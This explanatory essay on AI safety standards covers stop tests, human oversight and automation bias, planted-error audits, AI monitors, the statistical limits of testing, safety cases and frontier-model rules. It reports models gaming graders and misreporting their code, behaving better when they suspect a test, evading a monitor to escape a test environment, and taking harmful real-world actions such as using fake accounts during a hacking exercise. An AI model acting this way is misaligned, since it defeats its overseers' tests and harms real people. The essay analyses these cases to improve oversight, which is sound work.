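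The stop mechanism is the easier part to test. The auditor can pause the agent and list what is still running, as in the shop's hazard analysis. The auditor can also try to change the stop program from the agent's account, and that attempt should fail. Neither test requires knowing how the model will react to a stop command.

To test whether an agent is willing to stop, an evaluator could give it a long task, stress that finishing the task is important, and send a stop instruction that the agent is technically able to ignore. The evaluator records whether the agent stops, carries on, disables the stop program or starts a copy of itself. If the agent complies in all of 1,000 varied trials, its true rate of interference in such situations is probably below 0.3%. A company that issues 100 stop instructions a day could still see about one case of interference every three days. The result is also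 weak evidence about unfamiliar situations, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use.

The evaluator also needs a clear definition of interference. An agent that replies "stopping now will leave no complete copy of the orders" is giving the engineer valuable information, but it is resisting if it keeps deleting files while it argues. A workable rule is that the agent may warn the engineer but must suspend its actions in the meantime, unless the designers have specified in advance that it should finish the current step. The tests should also include false stop instructions, for example in a web page the agent reads, because an attacker can easily disable an agent that obeys anyone.

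A standard can therefore test whether a model is willing to be stopped. If the model interferes even a few times, that is good evidence of a problem, and the standard should require the provider to restrict the model's permissions until the provider fixes the cause. A test without interference is much weaker evidence that the model is willing, and should never excuse the provider from building a stop that works on an unwilling model.

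The agent's willingness to cooperate still matters when the stop mechanism isn't enough. The shop can cut off its own agent, but it can't directly stop a task that the agent has already passed to another company's system. The shop depends on the agent to report what it has delegated and help cancel the task. The engineer also has to know that something is wrong before stopping the agent, so an agent that hides its mistakes can keep running without resisting a stop.

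## Do human overseers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, like many of the draft standards, relies on a person to notice when an AI system goes wrong. People often miss a machine's errors, especially when the machine is usually right. They catch more errors under certain conditions, which a standard could require and an auditor could test for.

### The ironies of automation

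The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to monitor the automated ones.

Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A company also asks the operator to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, even though it usually installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator.

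Taking over is even harder, because skills fade without practice. An expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. An emergency may also require unusual actions, which take more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

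The crash of Air France flight 447 is an example. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, with the captain resting, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand. Neither had trained to fly manually at high altitude. They needed to hold a suitable pitch and thrust for about a minute, until the airspeed readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled.

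The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was getting worse, because the computers reject the sensor readings used for the warning when the measured speed is very low. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

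Lack of practice was only one cause, since no cockpit message clearly showed the crew that the airspeed readings disagreed. Engineers had classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly diagnose it and follow the procedure. Boeing later made a similar assumption about MCAS.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, the combination did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks and got opposite results on two of them:

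| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The other experiments followed the same pattern. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. This pattern is a problem for oversight because companies tend to install AI where it outperforms their staff. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

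The experiments, which date from 2020 to mid-2023, measured overall performance. But an overseer who slightly lowers average performance may still be worth having if they catch the rare disastrous error, so what people do when the AI is wrong matters more.

Some researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

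The same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians short case histories of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A good model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on, which should have revealed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

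### Lost practice and too many alarms

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. In the three months before the system was introduced, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors had more than 27 years' experience on average.

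This evidence is only suggestive, because the doctors' circumstances changed too. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Either change would have the same effect on a patient examined without AI. Doctors tend to find more with the AI switched on. An earlier analysis of 20 randomised trials put the gain at about 8 percentage points, so a clinic could benefit overall and still be less prepared for a system failure.

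Alarms are supposed to spare people from constant watching, but hospitals have so many that staff stop responding. In 2013, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in a month from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked more than 12,000 of the heart-rhythm alarms, and 89% were false. The body that accredits American hospitals received reports of 80 deaths linked to alarms between 2009 and mid-2012. Nurses reasonably conclude from experience that most alarms are false. Telling them to be more vigilant won't change that, but cutting the number of false alarms might.

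### People who approve an agent's actions

Software agents cause a similar fatigue when they ask permission for each step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. People don't file reports when approval works, so these figures don't measure how often it fails.

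Overseers who do check an agent's work can check the wrong thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what the agent had produced, but they never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that the oversight works.

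Better displays can make this problem worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, so a company that judged the interface by surveying its staff would probably overestimate how much it helped.

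*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk of the task, but also on how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

### Does a human overseer make a bad system acceptable?

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight that most of these policies require, and that the policies cause harm. They let officials justify adopting a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who will check it, and they shift the blame for its mistakes to that person from the people who chose or built it.

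Blame for a crash can shift to the human overseer. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while the car's safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised the driver, but they also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

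The same objection applies to the EU AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty is hard to enforce and neglects the bias's causes in the system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, a provider could warn about the bias in the manual while the deployer gives each reviewer 600 cases a day.

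Defenders of oversight reply that it works when the overseer has enough time, the right information, the authority to say no, and independent grounds for judgement. The crew that faced the MCAS fault on the evening before the first 737 MAX crash had some of these advantages. An off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit with no flying to do, and the crew cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely.

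Of the conditions for effective oversight, organisations probably neglect independent grounds for judgement most often. A recruiter who sees only a candidate's score has no basis for disagreeing with it. Reading the application and writing down a rating before seeing the score would provide one. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing" of this kind as a possible remedy for loss of skill. However, it takes much of the time that the AI was meant to save, so employers will be tempted to drop it.

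The reply is right about what oversight can achieve, but it answers Green's objection only where somebody has checked that the conditions hold. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and then show evidence that its form of oversight works. A standard could require the same of providers and deployers.

### Automation bias, overload and training in the European draft

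CEN's draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could supply some of that evidence. One clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. Other clauses cover overload, reviewing the assignment of oversight duties, and training material for overseers. For remote biometric identification, the draft adds requirements on reviewers' competence and independence, and on technical measures to stop the system from releasing an unreviewed match.

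The clause on testing is the most valuable of these because awareness alone does little. The recruiter's case illustrates why independence should apply well beyond biometrics. Written training material is a weak remedy by itself. Bainbridge warned that people who learn about a process only in a classroom will understand and remember little of it. She recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The clinics could do something similar by scheduling regular days without AI and tracking each doctor's detection rate on those days.

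Inspectors have little experience in testing oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is *effective*. An inspector can confirm that a button exists, but effectiveness also depends on the overseers, their workload and how often the system makes mistakes.

### Planting errors to measure oversight

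Airports already measure how well their baggage screeners spot weapons. The screening machines occasionally add a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, record whether the screener spots it, and then reveal that it was a test.

An evaluator could do the same for the online shop's server agent. The evaluator takes 1,000 of the agent's requests for approval, has senior engineers confirm that 980 are sound, and alters the other 20 so that each would cause damage, for example by deleting a live database. The engineer on duty then reviews all 1,000 at the normal pace, on a test server where a missed error does no harm.

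| | Engineer refuses | Engineer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 planted errors | 14 | 6 |
| 980 sound requests | 49 | 931 |

The engineer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly refuses 5% of the sound requests. As with automated monitors, the test results have to include both figures. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 48% to 85%. Ten rounds with the same results would narrow that range to between 63% and 76%.

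Without the engineer, the agent would have made 20 mistakes. With the engineer, 55 requests end wrongly, 6 through missed errors and 49 through needless refusals. The review is still worthwhile if a missed error costs enough more than a needless refusal. If a share $\pi$ of requests are harmful, the engineer catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the rest, then, leaving aside the engineer's wages, the review pays when

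$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed error}}{\text{cost of a needless refusal}} > \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s} = \frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.02 \times 0.70} = 3.5$$

Losing a live database is far more than 3.5 times as bad as delaying a clean-up, so the shop should keep the engineer. But if only 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the loss has to be more than about 36 times as bad as the delay to justify the engineer's review. For low-stakes work, such a review may do more harm than good.

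The table does not show how much of the failure is due to automation bias, since some of the errors may be hard to see. To find out, the evaluator can give the same 20 commands to other engineers without telling them that an agent proposed them or showing them its reasons. If those engineers catch 90% of the errors, the agent's involvement probably explains much of the gap. This comparison also needs far more than 20 errors, because a difference between 18 and 14 could be due to chance.

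Providers could copy the experimental design in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) to compare approval screens. In the experiment, 80 volunteers used four different screens to make 960 decisions on a mix of unsafe and legitimate requests. Two of the screens showed the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around their cumulative consequences. Any difference in results between those two must come from the arrangement or from chance.

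Tests with planted errors can overstate how well an overseer catches real ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An engineer who encounters 20 errors in 1,000 requests may therefore be more alert than one who encounters a single error in a year. People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. The investigators of the Air France crash noted that crews generally avoid showing their usual lapses when a flight is being inspected. It is therefore better to spread the planted errors over several weeks and not announce them.

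Bainbridge raised a different objection, that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it. The evaluator can limit this loss of trust by planting few errors and revealing each one soon after the engineer's decision, as airports do. If the agent is reliable, the engineer will then know that most of the errors were tests.

### AI systems that watch other AI systems

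An engineer who spends 20 seconds on each action can review 1,440 in an eight-hour day without a break. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would need about 70 such engineers to review them all. Most companies will have an AI system read the actions first and pass only the doubtful ones to engineers.

In a small example from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions, allowed 8 and referred 10 to the user. The user therefore had fewer actions to review and still saw all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. But the model also referred 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. At that rate, the company's staff would get about 27,000 requests a day, enough to bring back approval fatigue.

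A more serious problem is that the monitor may miss the same things as the agent, or as a second monitor. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the misses have a correlation of $r$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$$

for $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$. Two identical copies that always fail together miss 10%, so the second adds nothing.

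AI models are likely to make correlated errors, because developers train them on much of the same text. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. An attacker can exploit shared weaknesses, since a web page that tricks an agent may also trick a monitor that reads it.

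Using a monitor from another developer helps somewhat, but giving the monitor different evidence probably helps more. For instance, it could compare the shop's databases before and after each action instead of reading the agent's account. The human reviewer needs separate evidence too, because a label reading "monitor found no problem" can itself cause automation bias. For the same reason, the planted-error test should cover the monitors and the people together. If the evaluator tests each separately and multiplies the miss rates, the combined rate will probably be too low.

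Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system was not working properly. People can read a random sample of the actions the monitors passed, but this mostly finds common failures, as do reviews of a medical chatbot's conversations. The company still has to rely on restricting the agents' permissions to protect against rare but irreversible damage.

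## Can testing show that a learning system is safe enough?

Checking a random sample of an agent's actions mostly reveals its common failures. Testing before release has the same limitation, because the number of trials determines how rare a failure the tester can rule out. Ruling out the rarest and worst failures would take far too long. Learning systems also violate several assumptions used to infer failure rates from trials, so their test results are often weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests.

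### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose that a system fails in a share $p$ of trials and that the trials do not affect one another. The chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

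If the online shop's agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful deletion, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful deletions on such tasks is below 1 in 1,000.

For a machine that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. Showing that it meets a target of $10^{-5}$ failures per hour, aviation's limit for a major failure, requires 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. A single failure during the test would extend it to 54 years. The limit for a catastrophic failure, $10^{-9}$ per hour, requires about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side could complete the shorter test in under two weeks, but would still need about 340 years for the longer one.

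Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined apparent ways around this problem. One is to record how failures become rarer as programmers fix errors, then extrapolate the curve, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. Another is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But the tester would have to show that the versions fail independently, and no experiment can show this at such low failure rates.

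In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using separate versions improves reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much.

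Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record allows anyone to predict. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure in $t$ hours, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

The system therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. To be 99% sure that it will run for a year without failing, the tester would first need to see it run for 99 years without failing.

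These papers were written when safety-critical programs had few copies. A popular AI model can run in a million sessions at once and accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. But those are hours of real use, so the public suffers any failures, and the record is informative only if somebody notices the failures.

### What engineers use besides testing

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Johnson and Butler explain in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. Calculating the whole system's reliability also requires a design with few interacting parts, whose failures affect one another in simple ways. A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. The original MCAS software, for example, met a specification that was itself flawed.

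Engineers also rely on rigorous development, experience with similar products and simple backups. These probably make failures rarer, but nobody knows how to derive a failure rate from a well-run process. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, judges that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while another part of the standard says that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

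Developers have little evidence other than tests that a large neural network is safe. Engineers can prove narrow properties of some networks, such as that a small change in an image will not change the network's answer, but nobody can write a complete specification of "a runway" or "a helpful reply". Developers therefore have to rely more heavily on tests.

### When the model recognises the test

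The $3/n$ rule applies only to conditions like those in the test. Conventional software and AI models can both receive unfamiliar inputs. Unlike conventional software, some AI models may also behave better because they recognise that they may be in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

凤凰网 reports that in one set of pre-release tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that possibility. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic stated in November 2026 that the model voices such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

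Anthropic also used tools that read the model's internal activity to check whether treating a situation as a test affected its choices. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed or whether it got better or worse.

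A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions opened with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days. The experiment also tested only one cue, which was deliberately obvious.

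Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 3,000 runs and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 120 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

A standard could require evaluators to run the same tasks with and without cues that they are tests, and to publish the difference in results. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be ambiguous, because a model that already treats every task as a test could behave the same either way. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with test awareness that the model does not put into words.

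Models can also mistake real life for a test. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

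Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise at AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This is sound advice, because a model that harms people whenever it thinks they are simulated will harm real people if it mistakes them for simulated ones.

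Newer models have behaved better in this exercise, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested. The two explanations have opposite implications for how the models will behave in use, and the test results alone cannot show which is correct.

Evaluators can be wrong about the test conditions too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during exercises. An evaluation partner told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases but missed the fourth. It found no others as serious in a search of 481 million.

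### When the trials are not independent

The $3/n$ rule counts every trial as new evidence, but a hundred versions of one question are not worth a hundred different questions. If trials come in groups of $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, $n$ trials are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the shop's 3,000 test tasks are 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 59 independent tasks, and the upper bound is about 5% instead of 0.1%.

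Repeating questions is still useful because a model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Suppose that two models both score 97% when a tester asks each question once. The tester then asks each question ten times and counts only those a model always gets right. A model that fails the same 3% of questions every time still scores 97%, while one whose errors fall at random drops to about 74%.

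The more steps a task has, the more likely an inconsistent agent is to make an error. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 5 steps without an error 86% of the time, but 50 steps only 22% of the time. The best or average result on single steps is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent can finish a job.

Agents that work together can also influence one another. Suppose each of 256 agents, working alone, would cheat on 1 in 1,000 tasks. If each does one task, the chance that at least one cheats is $1 - 0.999^{256}$, or about 23%. If the others see that the cheating was accepted and copy it, cheating can spread through the network.

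A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore record a low rate of cheating and then see much of the network cheat at once. It needs to test the agents in the arrangement it will use, and should count a network of 256 agents as one trial. Bounding the rate of network-wide failures at 1 in 1,000 would then take 3,000 networks, or 768,000 agents.

### When the product keeps changing

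Evidence from 34 years of running applies only to the version tested. A developer that replaces its model every three months would need about 137 copies running day and night to complete the test before the next release, and the results would then apply to a model it was about to withdraw.

Evaluators can't easily judge how much of the evidence about one version applies to the next. Four days before the Fable 5.2 experiment, peralice published findings that models often keep cheating even when the test is obvious. An evaluator relying on the Fable 5.1 results would have expected Fable 5.2 to behave much the same with and without the cue.

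Even if an agent's weights stay the same, its operator may give it a new tool, rewrite its instructions or connect it to another company's agent. Any of these changes can produce behaviour that the old tests never covered. A standard should therefore link test results to the whole configuration and specify which changes require new tests.

### When passing the test is not doing the job

To count failures, a tester needs a measure that separates failure from success. Such a measure is easy to define for a lift. For a model that writes software or advises people, the measure is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

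This can go wrong without any cheating. Suppose that a measured score $M$ is the true quality $W$ plus an unrelated error $e$, and that both vary in a bell curve around an average of zero. If a developer picks an answer because its score is high, its expected quality is

$$E[W \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If these are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really only about 2 points better. The harder the developer selects for the score, the more points of error the winner contains.

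A capable model can also find outputs that raise the score but make the result worse. If the shop rates its agent by how many alerts it closes, the agent can close them without fixing anything. In one of peralice's tests, a model had to make a program run faster, but the timer covered only one function. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside that function and tailored the program to the test data, so the measured time improved more than the program did.

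On other tasks, Fable 5.2 misstated the numbers its own code used. The model's account was so plausible that peralice at first thought the automated grader's reports of cheating were mistakes.

If a grader catches only a share $d$ of real failures, $n$ trials with no recorded failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of about $3/(dn)$, at 95% confidence. A grader that catches 80% of failures therefore raises the bound by only 25% compared with a perfect grader. But if the grader cannot detect a certain kind of failure, the tests give no bound on the rate of that kind, however many trials the tester runs.

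The tester also has to decide what counts as a trial. AISI tested whether models could break out of a weakly protected test environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is a better guide to what the model can do if it tries, and the 16% figure to how often it succeeded in this test.

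### Which AI technology can meet a safety standard?

The ISO/IEC technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI technology by whether engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires.

| Class | What engineers can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing safety standards are enough to develop and check it | A short decision rule that engineers can read |
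| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can state the properties needed and find other methods to show them | A runway detector with a stated operating domain and a monitor |
| III | Nobody knows a set of properties and methods that would be enough | An agent that plans its own actions across open-ended tasks |

The report also assigns a level to how the AI is used. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that function. At level C, it is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it is separate enough to have no effect. The shop's agent would be at level C if a short program decided whether deletions go ahead, because the agent could send that program more dangerous requests but could not approve them. If the agent approved its own deletions, it would be at level A.

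TR 5469 contains no requirements, but ISO/IEC's drafts of TS 22440 build on its scheme in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The scheme is useful because it allows engineers to conclude that no adequate method exists. But the line between classes II and III depends on judgement, and a developer has an interest in placing its product in class II, so an outside assessor should decide.

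### How does a safety case work?

If no single test is enough, the developer has to combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case organizes this evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Each claim is supported by narrower claims, and the narrowest are supported directly by evidence.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, applies this approach to self-driving cars and other autonomous products. The maker has to write a safety case that covers a long list of topics and known pitfalls, and an independent assessor examines it. The standard sets no pass mark and no required number of test miles. After release, the maker uses "safety performance indicators" to check that the claims in the case still hold. For example, if the case assumes that a car misjudges its distance from a cyclist in at most one of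 10,000 encounters, the maker has to keep tracking how often this happens.

The shop could argue as follows that its agent will permanently destroy needed records in fewer than one in a million tasks:

1. The agent requests a harmful deletion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. It made no such request in 3,000 test tasks.
2. The checking program approves fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. It blocked all 3,000 that testers planted.
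3. The agent cannot delete records in any other way. An audit of its permissions found no other route, and an outside security team failed to find one.
4. The combined rate is therefore below $\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}$, or one in a million.

The multiplication is the weakest step because it is valid only if the agent's real harmful requests are as easy to block as the planted ones. If a faulty copying program marks an incomplete copy as "complete", the agent could read that mark and ask to delete the original, and the checking program could read the same mark and approve. In the worst case, the checking program blocks none of the agent's real mistakes, and the bound goes back to 1 in 1,000. At 200 tasks a night, the shop could then lose records every five nights on average, instead of once in about 14 years.

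A reviewer can use the written argument to find this flaw and see how to fix it. The checking program could count the records in both databases instead of relying on the mark, and the shop could keep a 30-day backup that the agent cannot access.

The same weakness can appear in arguments about the most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this kind of structured argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of its claims is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four claims support this, none stronger than "unlikely". They draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and Anthropic's alignment tests. Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not share a flaw. Evaluation awareness, which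 Anthropic lists as a limitation, could have distorted both the current tests and the evidence from earlier models.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, only about a year old, had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a formality.

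Leveson argues that the format encourages this. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and a developer with a release date has even more reason to. She wants analysts to look for ways the system is unsafe, as they do in STPA. Defenders of the format can fairly reply that companies also fill in checklists without thinking, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack.

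Both sides could accept a requirement that a separate team write the strongest case against release. That team would have the same access to the system as the developer and the power to run its own tests. UL 4600 helps by listing pitfalls and requiring an independent assessor, but an assessor who reads only the evidence the developer chose to collect may not discover what is missing.

Developers should also have to say in advance which test results would change their judgment of the risk. Anthropic did lower its confidence after the hacking incidents, and now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear which biological test result would have put the model over the next risk threshold. If a company doesn't name that result in advance, it can accept each slightly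 worse result as close enough to the last. If the shop had to name the test result that would make it withdraw the agent's permission to delete files, an auditor could check whether it kept its word.

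## What do the rules for the most capable models require?

The rules for the most capable models rely heavily on commitments like that one. The developer writes down how much risk it will accept and how it will test for that risk, and then has to follow that plan. The European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of them sets a figure for how reliably people must be able to stop a model, or for how often a model may evade a monitor.

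### Which models count

The figure that these laws do fix is the amount of computation that goes into training. For a language model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens of text, a common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and it places its strictest duties on models in that category. California's law starts at $10^{26}$, so it would not cover this model. It also applies many of its duties only to developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars.

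Anyone with the training records can check how much computation was used to train a model, but that measures the effort put into training rather than how dangerous the model is. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computation threshold within a few years.

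### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Like a harmonised standard, the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to follow it that summer. But signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

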